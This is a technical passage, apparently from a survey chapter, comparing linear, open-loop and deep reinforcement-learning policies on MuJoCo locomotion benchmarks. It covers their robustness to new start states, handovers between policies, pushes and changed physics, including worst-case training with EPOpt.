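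Dividing by *σ_R* matters most late in training. Once a humanoid runs fast, a slight change in the policy's weights can make it fall early, so the returns vary more and *σ_R* grows. Mania and colleagues report that without the division, the steps at iteration 300 would have been a thousand times larger than at the start. Normalizing the sensor readings keeps one that varies between 90 and 100 from outweighing one that varies between −1 and 1. Without normalization, they could not train a linear policy for Humanoid. The natural gradient makes a similar correction, because the Fisher matrix of a linear policy contains the variances of the readings in the visited states. Keeping only the best directions reduced the episodes needed on Walker2d from 89,600 to 24,000.

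Mania and colleagues also subtracted the survival bonus from the reward during training, because with the bonus the search settled on policies that stood still for a thousand steps. They used the default reward only for the final scores. They suspect that the bonus was there to help policies with noisy commands, which keep moving whether or not they have learned to walk. The change makes the comparison between ARS and algorithms trained on the full reward less fair, but it doesn't affect what a linear policy can express.

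The best linear policies that ARS found, across all settings and three seeds, averaged 11,600 on Humanoid and 11,389 on Walker2d. Mania and colleagues found no higher score for either task in the literature. With the current reward weights, a Humanoid score of 11,600 means running at more than 5 metres per second. Picking the best of many runs is fair here, since one good linear policy is enough to show that such policies exist.

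ARS does not always train successfully, however. It takes little compute (on a machine with 48 processors, half of the Humanoid runs reached 6,000 points within 21 minutes), so Mania and colleagues could repeat each task with 100 new random seeds. Training succeeded about 70% of the time, except on Walker2d, where it succeeded only 20% of the time. At Walker2d's rate, three random seeds would all fail about half the time. Some failed runs needed only more training. On Humanoid, the slower seeds produced robots that hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl.

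### Stronger networks

TRPO was soon no longer the strongest baseline available. Mania and colleagues also compared ARS with SAC, then a new method. They averaged ARS over three seeds and took the network scores from published graphs based on five.

| Task | Simulator steps | Linear (ARS) | Network (SAC) | Network (TRPO) | Best linear policy found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | ≈3,000 | ≈1,250 | 3,909 |
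| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | ≈3,500 | ≈800 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | ≈2,500 | ≈0 | 5,146 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | ≈11,500 | ≈1,800 | 6,722 |

The linear policy roughly matches a deep network on the first three tasks but does much worse on HalfCheetah, where it averaged about 5 metres per second and the SAC network averaged more than 11. The gap matters because HalfCheetah's return depends almost entirely on speed.

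It is harder to say whether the linear policy or the search algorithm caused the gap. Rajeswaran and colleagues used the same algorithm for both policies and got 4,149 from the linear policy and 6,620 from the RBF policy, which suggests that the form of the policy caused the gap. But ARS later found a linear policy that scored 6,722, so 4,149 was not the limit for linear policies, and a better search might find a higher score still. Training a linear policy with SAC would have distinguished between the two explanations, but neither group did so.

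The number of training steps also matters. Raffin and colleagues gave every algorithm one million steps and ten seeds on version 4 of the tasks. SAC beat ARS on everything except Swimmer, scoring 10,538 against 2,195 on HalfCheetah and 3,192 against 444 on Walker2d. A million steps is very little for random search on Walker2d, where ARS had reached only 894 after as many steps in its original evaluation. So linear policies can match the TRPO networks of 2017, and with many training steps they can beat early SAC on some tasks. With few samples, or on HalfCheetah, deep networks win clearly.

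### Controllers that ignore the robot's state

Even a linear policy responds to what the robot senses, whereas an open-loop controller plays back a fixed sequence of commands regardless of what happens to the robot's body.

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, learned such programs for Ant and HalfCheetah. Their algorithm runs the current sequence of commands and records the states. By regression on recent runs, it estimates how a small change in the state or command at step *t* alters the next state, which gives two matrices, *A_t* and *B_t*. It then works backwards from the end of the episode:

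$$\lambda_t=\nabla_s r_t+A_t\lambda_{t+1},\qquad u_t\leftarrow u_t+\eta\left(\nabla_u r_t+B_t\lambda_{t+1}\right)$$

The vector *λ_t* estimates how much the remaining reward would change if the state at step *t* shifted slightly. Each command *u_t* then moves in the direction that increases the total reward, with step size *η*.

These fixed programs performed about as well as SAC across 20 training runs per task, over episodes of 100 steps, a tenth of the usual length. The starting pose still varied at random, and Ant and HalfCheetah have some of the widest reset noise of the standard tasks, so the robots tolerated small differences in pose without any correction. The method also worked at 200 and 300 steps. Eberhard and colleagues attribute this to stability, meaning that these two bodies did not amplify small errors along the motions that training produced.

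An upright pendulum amplifies small deviations. A 1 kg pendulum that starts a thousandth of a radian off balance tips too far to recover in under two seconds, so no ordinary fixed sequence of actions can hold it up. Success without feedback on Ant and HalfCheetah therefore suggests that the default versions of these tasks require little balance. The result is weaker evidence about Hopper and Walker2d, which Eberhard and colleagues did not test.

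Raffin and colleagues did test them, with a program even simpler than a free list of commands. Each joint follows a sine wave:

$$q_i^{\text{des}}(t)=a_i\sin\big(\theta_i(t)+\varphi_i\big)+b_i$$

The phase *θ_i* advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while the sine is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method, sets the amplitudes *a_i*, offsets *b_i*, phase shifts *φ_i* and speeds. The search sets only seven numbers for Hopper, because its offsets are zero and the first phase shift is fixed.

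| Task | Network (SAC) | Linear (ARS) | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 240 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |

Raffin and colleagues call the oscillators' performance respectable. That fits Swimmer, where the oscillators beat every learned policy, and to some extent HalfCheetah. It is generous for Hopper and Ant at the basic budget, since standing still for a full episode would earn about 1,000 points on either. The paper also describes the oscillators as comparable to PPO, but its table lists the same PPO mean and error for Hopper and Walker2d, down to the last digit, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.

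The oscillators are also less blind than the name "open-loop" implies. They produce target angles, and a separate controller turns the targets into torques:

$$\text{torque}_i=k_p\left(q_i^{\text{des}}(t)-q_i\right)-k_d\,\dot q_i$$

This controller senses the joint's angle *q_i* and velocity. The whole system is a linear policy with two weights per joint and an offset that changes with time. It ignores the height and tilt of the torso, which a hopper would need to sense to recover its balance. Raffin and colleagues count the joint controller as part of the environment because many real robots come with one. The programs that Eberhard and colleagues learned had no joint controller.

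Ignoring the torso protects the oscillators from some sensor faults. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor, or made it output a constant value, SAC's scores fell quickly, but the oscillators were unaffected because they did not use that sensor. ARS and PPO also lost performance, though less than SAC. A second SAC policy, trained with noise on the same sensor, learned to disregard it and still scored well, so the first had depended on a reading it did not need. Pushes did hurt the oscillators, which cannot recover from a fall.

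The same study also tested both kinds of controller on a cat-sized robot with four springy legs. In simulation, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators 0.55. On the real robot, SAC reached 0.04 and the oscillators 0.36, the fastest walk yet recorded for that machine. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors could not follow. Neither controller had trained on varied physics or with a reward for smooth motion, so these results do not show the best that SAC could do.

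### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Recht, who co-wrote the random-search paper, concluded in a blog post that "these MuJoCo demos are easy." He argued that conferences should stop accepting or rejecting papers based on their scores on these demos.

Good policies for these tasks can be simple, and a few dozen weights can describe one for Hopper. They are not always easy to find, as the 20% success rate on Walker2d shows. No one knows the highest possible score on any of these tasks, so a task can look solved until a better method arrives. HalfCheetah looked solved at 4,800 points, but within about a year SAC had more than doubled that score. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the usual thresholds are easy to reach, but not the broader claim that the tasks are easy.

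Recht also blames the simulator. When a foot hits the ground, the forces on a robot change abruptly, which is much of why walking is hard to control. MuJoCo smooths these contacts to speed up simulation. As evidence, Recht shows four humanoid gaits that pass the 6,000-point threshold but look nothing like walking, and says that even the gait that scored 11,600 points might not work in reality.

However, odd gaits are weak evidence against the contact model. The reward favors speed and staying upright, so a strange gait that achieves both would score well even in a perfect simulator. Training the same policies under sharper contacts would test the claim directly. The four-legged robot of Raffin and colleagues shows that a policy can depend on flaws in a simulator, but that simulation ran on PyBullet, and its flaw was the lack of a motor model. The policy that failed on the robot was a deep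 network, so jerky commands are not unique to linear policies.

Mania and colleagues recommend a different benchmark, the linear quadratic regulator, as does Recht. Its next state is a linear function of the current state and command plus some noise, and its cost is quadratic, as in the linearized pendulum. The best policy is linear, and textbook methods compute it exactly when the equations are known. An experimenter can therefore measure how far any learned policy falls short of the best one, which isn't possible on the locomotion tasks. On a slowly unstable example with three state variables, ARS found nearly optimal policies, but fitting a model to the data and computing the policy from that model took orders of magnitude fewer samples. The regulator has no contacts or falls, so it can't replace a test of legged movement.

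Rajeswaran and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from their scores, writing that the benchmarks are insufficient to settle which kind of policy is best for control. A likely reason is that the tasks cover little of the state space. Almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough region, and a hopper that always starts upright and never leans more than 11 degrees stays in a small region. When the researchers made the walker start some episodes lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up but walked less efficiently than the network.

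### Harder humanoid tasks

Newer benchmarks are more demanding. In HumanoidBench, a simulated humanoid must sit down or balance as well as walk and run. MuJoCo Playground includes humanoids that follow steering commands over rough ground. *FastDSAC* (Lu, Dun and colleagues, 2026) compares five deep algorithms on four Playground tasks with three seeds each. PPO levelled off far below the others on all four, and the methods differed most on the harder terrain. *TD-GRPC* (2025) sorts HumanoidBench tasks by how well SAC, two planning-based methods and its own algorithm solve them. Both comparisons include only deep methods, so they cannot show whether a linear policy would perform as well.

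The form of the policy clearly matters on at least one newer task. Lee and Yu (2026), in *PRISM*, trained humanoids with PPO to follow velocity commands on flat ground. A standard network survived the full 24 seconds in 51% of episodes, and a wider one in 52%. They then changed only the first layer, so that it also multiplied pairs of weighted sums of the readings:

$$\psi(x)=A_1(x)+s\,A_1(x)\odot A_2(x)$$

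Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are linear functions of the input plus a constant, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and *s* is a learned scale. Lee and Yu motivate the change by noting that forces in a moving body depend on products of joint velocities. Survival rose to 92.5% over five seeds, with the same number of parameters as the wider network. The gains were much smaller on other tasks. In a test of copying reference motions, tracking error fell only from 1.104 to 1.050.

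A purely linear policy never multiplies one input by another, so a command to walk faster can shift its motor outputs by a constant but cannot change how strongly the policy reacts to a lean. The Gym robots only have to run forward, so their policies never need to change that reaction. A policy for a humanoid that must walk at many speeds may well need to, but the PRISM comparison did not include a linear policy.

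Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, gave a linear policy that ability. Their simulated humanoid imitates a recorded motion, and its command at each step is

$$a_t=K_t s_t+k_t+\hat a_t$$

where *â_t* contains the joint angles of the recorded motion. A small network computes the weights *K_t* and the constants *k_t* from the recorded pose alone, without seeing the actual state of the robot. For a fixed recording, the result is a linear policy whose weights follow a timetable. It matched ordinary networks on walking, running, a backflip and parkour moves, and sometimes did better. The authors had not expected this, since the design greatly restricts what the policy can do.

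This is the best evidence that linear feedback works beyond the Gym tasks, but it comes from policies that stay near one known motion. The comparison did not include a single fixed matrix like the ones ARS trains. Xie and colleagues criticize the ARS gaits for their unrealistic, high-frequency leg movements. They discourage such jitter by penalizing large entries in *K_t*, because these turn small changes in the state into large changes in the commands.

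### Linear policies for real robots

The timetabled linear policies also work outside simulation. Xie and colleagues used them to make a physical four-legged robot with an arm hop while swinging the arm. The robot's joint controllers turned the policies' target angles into torques.

Engineers may also choose a linear policy because it can run on cheap hardware. *Gait Library Synthesis for Quadruped Robots via Augmented Random Search* (2019) describes a policy for Stoch 2, a low-cost four-legged robot. The policy had to run on a single small microcontroller. It is an 18-by-12 matrix, trained with ARS, that turns the 12 motor angles into 18 control points for the gait. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion on Sloped Terrains* (Paigwar, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) used ARS to train a policy for the same robot on slopes. This policy uses the tilt of the torso and the slope of the ground to adjust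 each foot's planned path. In simulation, the robot kept walking when the slope changed and when it was pushed.

In the slope design, the linear policy is only one part of the system. A geometric solver converts the foot paths into joint angles, and a standard feedback controller tracks those angles. Engineers designed the nonlinear part by hand, so the result supports linear policies that are combined with such components. The ARS policies in Gym, by contrast, had to produce every motor torque directly from the sensor readings.

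## What happens when a trained policy starts elsewhere or is pushed?

The scores for the linear policies and deep networks in these comparisons come from episodes that began close to one upright pose. The most direct further test is to keep the robot and its physics the same but start the episode in a different state. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) defines robustness as a policy's performance from a separate, broader start-state distribution. Pushing the robot mid-stride tests much the same ability.

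### Wider starting poses

Reda and colleagues replaced PyBullet's default range of starting joint angles, ±0.1 radians, with a fraction *κ* of what each joint allows:

$$\theta_i\sim\mathcal U\big(\kappa\,\theta_i^{\min},\;\kappa\,\theta_i^{\max}\big)$$

Here *θ*ᵢ^min and *θ*ᵢ^max are the joint's lower and upper limits, so *κ* = 1 covers its whole range. They trained policies with TD3 on narrow start ranges and tested them on wider ones. They also trained a specialist for each wider range. Every result is an average over ten seeds. The last two columns of the table split each drop into a change in difficulty and a robustness gap.

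| Robot (score on narrow starts) | *κ* | Specialist | Policy trained on narrow starts | Change in difficulty | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (3,422) | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 | 283 | 1,492 |
| HalfCheetah (2,808) | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 | 807 | −116 |
| Hopper (2,300) | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 | 678 | 336 |
| | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 | 943 | 596 |
| | 0.4 | 995 | 397 | 1,305 | 598 |
| | 0.5 | 529 | 326 | 1,771 | 203 |
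| | 1 | 529 | 326 | 1,771 | 203 |
| Walker2D (2,459) | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 | 100 | 1,715 |
| | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 | 667 | 1,593 |
| | 0.6 | 1,497 | 131 | 962 | 1,366 |
| | 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 | 1,204 | 1,195 |
| | 1 | 585 | 10 | 1,874 | 575 |

On Walker2D at *κ* = 0.5, the policy trained on narrow starts drops from 2,459 points to 199. The specialist scores 1,793 there, so 667 of the lost points reflect harder starts and the other 1,593 are the robustness gap. At *κ* = 0.3, the specialist scores only 4% below the original score, so these starts are hardly more difficult, yet the policy trained on narrow starts loses 74%.

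Walker2D's gap then shrinks as the starts get wider, because the specialist does badly too. At *κ* = 1 the policy scores 10 points, which suggests that the robot falls almost at once, yet the gap is only 575. Some of these starts may be impossible to recover from. The specialist may also be undertrained, since Reda and colleagues found that wider starts slow learning. In that case the true gap is larger than the measured one.

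Most of Hopper's drop counts as a change in difficulty at every width, though the same doubt about the specialists applies. Hopper's scores at *κ* = 0.5 and *κ* = 1 are identical to the hundredth of a point in both columns. One of these rows is probably a copying error, because Walker2D's specialist loses two thirds of its score between the same two values of *κ*.

HalfCheetah is the exception, with a slightly negative gap of 116 points. Reda and colleagues point out that HalfCheetah and Ant are both stable once they have dropped to the ground, and quickly settle into similar states from many different starting poses. This fits the HalfCheetah result and that of Ant's specialist, which lost only 8%. It doesn't explain why the Ant policy trained on narrow starts lost half its score. One possible reason is that a fall ends the episode on Ant but not on HalfCheetah, so a HalfCheetah policy that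 starts badly still has time to recover. HalfCheetah's negative gap may also be due to chance, since the table gives no spread across seeds.

Reda and colleagues caution that they used only one algorithm and fairly simple robots. Their test also changes only the joint angles, and random joint angles can produce poses that no running robot would pass through.

### Taking over from another policy

A fairer set of starts would contain only states from which a good policy can carry on. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, found such states by taking them from the runs of other well-trained policies, which they call strangers. The relay test works as follows:

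1. Train ten policies with each of four algorithms on each of four MuJoCo tasks, which makes 160 policies.
2. Let one of them, the stranger, run 200 episodes, and keep the 100 with the highest returns.
3. Pick five states from each of these episodes, all at least 500 steps before the end.
4. Put another policy in control from each state. It fails if the episode ends in a fall within 500 steps.

Lan and colleagues call a state controllable if a high-return run passes through it and continues for long enough afterwards. The third step guarantees this, because the stranger kept going for at least 500 more steps. They also measured how often the strangers failed from their own states, and the rate never exceeded 4%. The strangers therefore serve one purpose of a specialist, which is to show that success from these states is possible.

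On Humanoid, PPO policies failed 3.9% of ordinary tests (listed in the results table as the failure rate from the policies' own states) but 81.6% of tests that began in the states of other PPO policies. This is a robustness gap of about 78 percentage points in success rate, even though the robot, physics and training algorithm were the same.

The next table gives failure rates in percent. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average across the four kinds of stranger. "Robust PPO" means SA-PPO on Humanoid and ATLA-PPO on the other tasks. Both are PPO variants that train a policy to tolerate small adversarial changes in its sensor readings.

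| Task | Strangers, own states | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.1–3.9 | 34–84 | 61–96 | 78–93 | 63–77 |
| Walker2d | 0–0.8 | 15–27 | 25–37 | 70–87 | 75–89 |
| Hopper | 0–0.9 | 24–33 | 20–44 | 57–70 | 37–44 |
| Ant | 0.6–1.3 | 2–3 | 8–10 | 3–4 | 3–4 |

Ant is easy, which Lan and colleagues attribute to its four legs. They left out HalfCheetah because its episodes do not end when it falls. On the other three tasks, every algorithm fails often. SAC usually fails least, which they suggest is partly due to its bonus for varied actions. However, SAC and TD3 trained for three million steps and PPO for only one million, so the comparison is uneven. Training against altered sensor readings gave little protection, and on Walker2d the policies trained this way did slightly worse than ordinary PPO.

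These failures are hard to predict from ordinary test scores. On Humanoid, SAC averaged 5,646 points in normal episodes and PPO 5,173, a difference of less than 10%. When started from the states of SAC strangers, SAC failed 38% of the time and PPO 84%. SAC's failure rate also had a spread of 34 percentage points, so individual policies with similar scores must fail at very different rates.

Most failures come soon after the handover. When SAC policies took over from other SAC policies on Humanoid, 21% failed within 50 steps and 31% within 100, compared with 38% over the full 500. Lan and colleagues observed that each policy balances by holding the upper body in one fixed posture, which differs between policies. A policy that takes over has to move the body from the previous policy's posture into its own without losing balance.

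The termination condition could have inflated these rates by stopping robots that were about to recover. Lan and colleagues tested this by letting SAC continue after a "fall" and counting a failure only if it earned under 1,000 points in the next 500 steps. A normal score is about 2,800. The failure rate on other SAC policies' states dropped from 38% to 32%, so some of the stopped robots would have recovered, but most would not.

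The results also depend on which policies serve as strangers. Lan and colleagues trained 40 more SAC policies with random learning rates, network sizes and other settings, and used the ten best as strangers. Ordinary SAC policies failed only 17% of the time from these strangers' states, possibly because the strangers ran more slowly and were easier to take over from. Relay failure rates measured with different sets of strangers are therefore hard to compare.

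### Restarting from old states

If unfamiliar states cause the failures, training from such states should help. Lan and colleagues first started about 90% of a new SAC policy's training episodes in states reached by policies they had already trained. When those states came from a single policy, the failure rate on Humanoid rose from 38% to 56%, perhaps because the new policy overfitted to that policy's way of running. With states from eight policies, the failure rate fell to 11%, but training eight extra policies to get one robust policy takes a lot of compute.

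Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), the less resource-intensive method, uses states from the policy's own earlier runs. A policy moves differently as it learns, so its old runs contain many states that its current runs do not. STA stores an old state if the reward over the next 50 steps was in the top 75% of the latest batch. About nine in ten training episodes then start from a stored state and last up to 100 steps.

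STA also uses SAC's critic to choose among the stored states: before each restart, it draws five and picks the one with the lowest estimate. In the relay test on Humanoid, the critic's estimates averaged 103 for states of SAC strangers from which the policy failed, 305 for those from which it succeeded, and 590 for the policy's own states. A low estimate is therefore a sign that the policy may fail, although the critic underestimates the value of the strangers' states that the policy can handle. From those states, the policy earned 2,733 points over 500 steps, almost as many as the strangers had.

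The table shows failure rates from the states of SAC strangers.

| Task | Ordinary SAC | Starts from 16 other policies | STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

After the same three million steps, STA's ordinary returns were as high as SAC's or slightly higher on all three tasks. The improvement requires both the restarts and STA's method of choosing restart states. The failure rate on Humanoid was 20% when STA picked its restart states at random, and 34% when ordinary SAC kept all its old data but never restarted from old states.

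The Walker2d and Hopper figures somewhat overstate STA's robustness, because Lan and colleagues chose one of its settings separately for each task after comparing the options on the same strangers used for the final test. With the Humanoid setting, STA failed 9.6% of the time on Walker2d and 14.1% on Hopper, still less than half of SAC's rate. On the hardest states, those of SA-PPO strangers on Humanoid, STA failed 25% of the time, compared with 84% for SAC. STA also needs to place the robot in any stored state, which is simple in a simulator but hard with a real robot.

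### More starts or wider starts

Starting states can vary in number as well as in range. Zhang and colleagues studied number and range separately with Thrower, their simulated throwing arm, whose target is a box. They trained PPO on a fixed list of random seeds, each of which sets one starting state and one box position. They then tested the policy on 100 test seeds and multiplied the starting state by a factor *m*. Scores closer to zero are better.

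| Training seeds | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 20 | *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −95.5 | −97.2 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −77.9 | −78.4 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.6 | −54.7 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −53.7 | −54.1 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −49.2 | −51.4 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

With 100 training seeds, moderately widening the test (multipliers up to 20) changes the score by less than 2 points, whereas going from one training seed to 100 improves it by about 51 points. Most of that improvement comes from the first five seeds.

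Each seed changes the box's position as well as the starting pose, so a policy trained on one seed has only ever thrown at one target. Much of the 51-point gain may come from learning to aim, so the result does not show that a hopper needs only five starting poses. When Zhang and colleagues made aiming harder by adding four more boxes and telling the policy which one to hit, 100 seeds were no longer enough to close the gap between training and test scores.

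Multiplying the starting range by 20 may also be a smaller change than it sounds. If Thrower's range is as small as Hopper's ±0.005, the wider range is only ±0.1, which is PyBullet's default for joint angles. And a throwing arm can't fall over, so an unusual start doesn't end the episode early as it would on Hopper or Walker2d.

Training on more seeds helped less when the sensors were faulty. When Zhang and colleagues added strong random noise to the sensor readings, the score of the policy trained on 100 seeds dropped from −49.8 to −93.7, close to the −114.8 of the policy trained on one seed.

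### Pushes

Some policies withstand large disturbances that were absent from training. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters with PPO to imitate recorded human motions. They tested their humanoid, which weighs 45 kg and is 1.62 m tall, by pushing its pelvis for 0.2 seconds halfway through a motion cycle and raising the force by 10 newtons at a time until it fell. The table gives the largest push that each policy tolerated.

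| Motion | Forward push | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 240 N | 300 N |
| Run | 720 N | 300 N |
| Spin kick | 690 N | 600 N |
| Backflip | 440 N | 100 N |
| Cartwheel | 200 N | 470 N |

A force of 720 N for 0.2 seconds would change the speed of a free 45 kg body by 3.2 metres per second. The limits vary greatly with direction, and the backflip policy tolerates more than four times as much force forwards as sideways. Peng and colleagues measured the limits at a single moment in each cycle, and mostly from one training run per motion. They did not train a policy specifically to withstand pushes, so the test shows that the policies are sturdy but not how close they come to the most force a policy could withstand.

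Peng and colleagues suspect that exploration noise during training explains much of this robustness, because random errors in the commands keep knocking the body off course and the policy has to learn to correct them. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it. Noise can't be sufficient by itself, since the TD3 policies of Reda and colleagues and the PPO and SAC policies in the relay test also trained with random noise on their commands and still failed from unfamiliar states. However, those states may be much further from a policy's usual motion than a push would take it, so noise could still help with pushes.

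DeepMimic differs from the standard tasks in several other ways that could matter as much:

- Each training episode starts at a random point of the recorded motion, so the starts cover the whole stride.
- The reward measures how closely the body matches the recording at every step. After a push, the policy therefore earns more by returning to the original motion.
- The policy outputs target angles for joint controllers instead of torques.
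- Training took 53 million samples for the run and 61 million for the walk, compared with one to three million in the relay test.

Peng and colleagues could have tested one of these explanations. They also trained a walking policy that always started at the same point, and it imitated the walk just as well (0.981 of the maximum score, against 0.980 with varied starts), but they report no push test for it. If much weaker pushes had made it fall, the varied starts would have been the more likely explanation.

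In the more recent *SCDP*, Carroll, Peng and colleagues (2026) did vary the noise. They trained policies for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, to copy an expert policy from recorded runs. During recording, they added random noise to the expert's commands, pushed the robot, did both, or did neither. They then tested each copy in 15-second simulated trials, abruptly changing the robot's velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second every one to three seconds. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot stayed upright.

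| Noise in the recordings (s.d.) | Walking, no pushes recorded | Walking, pushes recorded | Standing, no pushes recorded | Standing, pushes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7 | 98.2 | 32.5 | 98.2 |
| 0.06 | 79.4 | 99.0 | 78.4 | 99.3 |
| 0.12 | 98.0 | 99.5 | 81.6 | 87.1 |
| 0.18 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 82.4 | 97.5 |
| 0.24 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 88.2 |

In trials at a walking speed of 0.5 metres per second, adding noise to the commands raises success from 25% to over 99% even without recorded pushes, so random errors can supply enough examples of recovery. Carroll and colleagues call moderate noise essential, but their table shows 98% success without noise when the recordings include pushes. When the robot should stand still, noise is a poorer substitute for recorded pushes, and success without them never exceeds 82%.

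This supports part of the explanation for DeepMimic. Noise takes the robot into states it would not otherwise visit, and a policy can learn to recover from them. But the copy learned from an expert that already responded well in those states. A policy that learns by trial and error has to discover the response itself, and the experiment did not test whether exploration noise is enough for it to do so.

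For ordinary reinforcement learning, the comparison that matters is between policies trained with and without pushes. Raffin and colleagues did not make it. They pushed their deep and linear policies with 5 N in random directions, about 50 times per episode, but trained none of them on pushes. (Rajeswaran and colleagues had used pushes to compare narrow with wide training starts.)

In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained two SAC policies for MuJoCo's Humanoid. The first trained only on the nominal physics, and the second trained with varied physics, pushes, sensor noise and delays. To pass the test, each policy had to move the robot at least 3 metres forward without falling while 100 N pushes hit it. Over 40 test seeds, the first policy succeeded 60% of the time and the second 95%.

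If the second policy is treated as the specialist, the robustness gap is 35 percentage points, about four times the uncertainty from having only 40 test seeds. However, each result comes from a single training run. The second policy also trained on much more than pushes, so the test can't show which part of its training helped. A policy trained on pushes alone might do even better.

The ordinary policy was not fragile in general. For another task, Wei and colleagues kept only the disturbances that it survived on at least 90% of test seeds, including a 75 N push. Its success rate therefore fell from at least 90% to 60% when the force rose by a third, a drop that testing only at 75 N would have missed.

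Withstanding the 100 N pushes is also difficult for controllers that do not come from reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues gave AI coding agents an hour to write a controller without neural networks. None of the nine attempts reached the required 90% success rate, and the best succeeded on 67.5% of the test seeds, only slightly more than the ordinary SAC policy.

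## What happens when mass or friction changes, and does worst-case training help?

A push lasts a fraction of a second, and the robot then responds to commands as it did in training. A heavier torso or a more slippery floor changes the effect of every command for the whole episode. On Hopper, the policy can't read either change from its sensors.

### Hoppers trained at one mass

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) used TRPO to train three hopper policies, one each at torso masses of 3, 6 and 9, and then tested each policy over a range of masses. Even a mass slightly different from the one used in training could make the hopper fall as it tried to move forward, and none of the three policies succeeded at every mass.

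A fourth policy trained on many masses, drawn from a bell curve with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. Because this single policy hopped well at nearly every mass in the test, most of the single-mass policies' losses came from a lack of robustness rather than from the hoppers being harder to control. Training on many masses also reduced the fourth policy's return very little at any mass.

### Training on the worst episodes

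The method behind the fourth policy is EPOpt, short for ensemble policy optimization. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a number of settings of the physical constants (240 in the experiments) from a chosen distribution.
2. Run one episode in each setting with the current policy.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep the worst fraction *ε*.
4. Update the policy with TRPO on those episodes alone.

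The procedure approximately maximizes the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi;\rho_0,\phi)\;\big|\;J(\pi;\rho_0,\phi)\le q_\epsilon\big]$$

Here *q_ε* is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction *ε* of the settings. With *ε* = 1 the objective is the average return, and as *ε* shrinks it approaches the worst-case return.

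Suppose ten episodes return 3,400, 3,350, 3,300, 3,200, 3,100, 3,000, 2,900, 2,600, 1,100 and 700. The mean is 2,665. With *ε* = 0.2, the CVaR is the mean of the two lowest returns, which is 900. Suppose a more careful gait raised each of those two returns by 800 points and lowered each of the others by 250. The mean would fall to 2,625 but the CVaR would rise to 1,700, so EPOpt would favor the new gait and ordinary training would not.

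EPOpt matches the formula only approximately because it runs one episode per setting, so an episode where the hopper stumbles by bad luck on easy physics can also fall in the worst fraction.

Starting with a small *ε* made training unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues explain that the updates then mostly penalize bad episodes, which limits the exploration needed to find good ones. They therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and the chosen *ε* for the next 100.

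The main experiment varied four constants: torso mass (3 to 9), ground friction (1.5 to 2.5), damping in the foot joint, and armature, which is extra inertia at a joint. The table shows the spread of returns over a grid of test settings.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average physics only | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
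| Varied physics, *ε* = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| Varied physics, *ε* = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 | 3,430 |
| Varied physics, *ε* = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| Varied physics, *ε* = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| Varied physics, *ε* = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

All of the improvement in the mean comes from varying the physics. Training on only the worst episodes, by going from *ε* = 1 to *ε* = 0.1, lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. A return of 2,500 roughly means that the hopper stayed up for the full episode. By that standard, the policy trained on average physics fell in more than half of the tests, the *ε* = 1 policy in more than a quarter, and the *ε* = 0.1 policy in fewer than a tenth.

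The choice of *ε* matters. At 0.5, the low percentiles are no better than with ordinary averaging, and at 0.05, the mean drops by 10% and the 10th percentile is lower than at 0.1. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the percentiles don't capture variation across repeated training runs.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also held the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three constants. The resulting policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower range than when training varied mass too. So training with some kinds of variation gives some protection against another kind.

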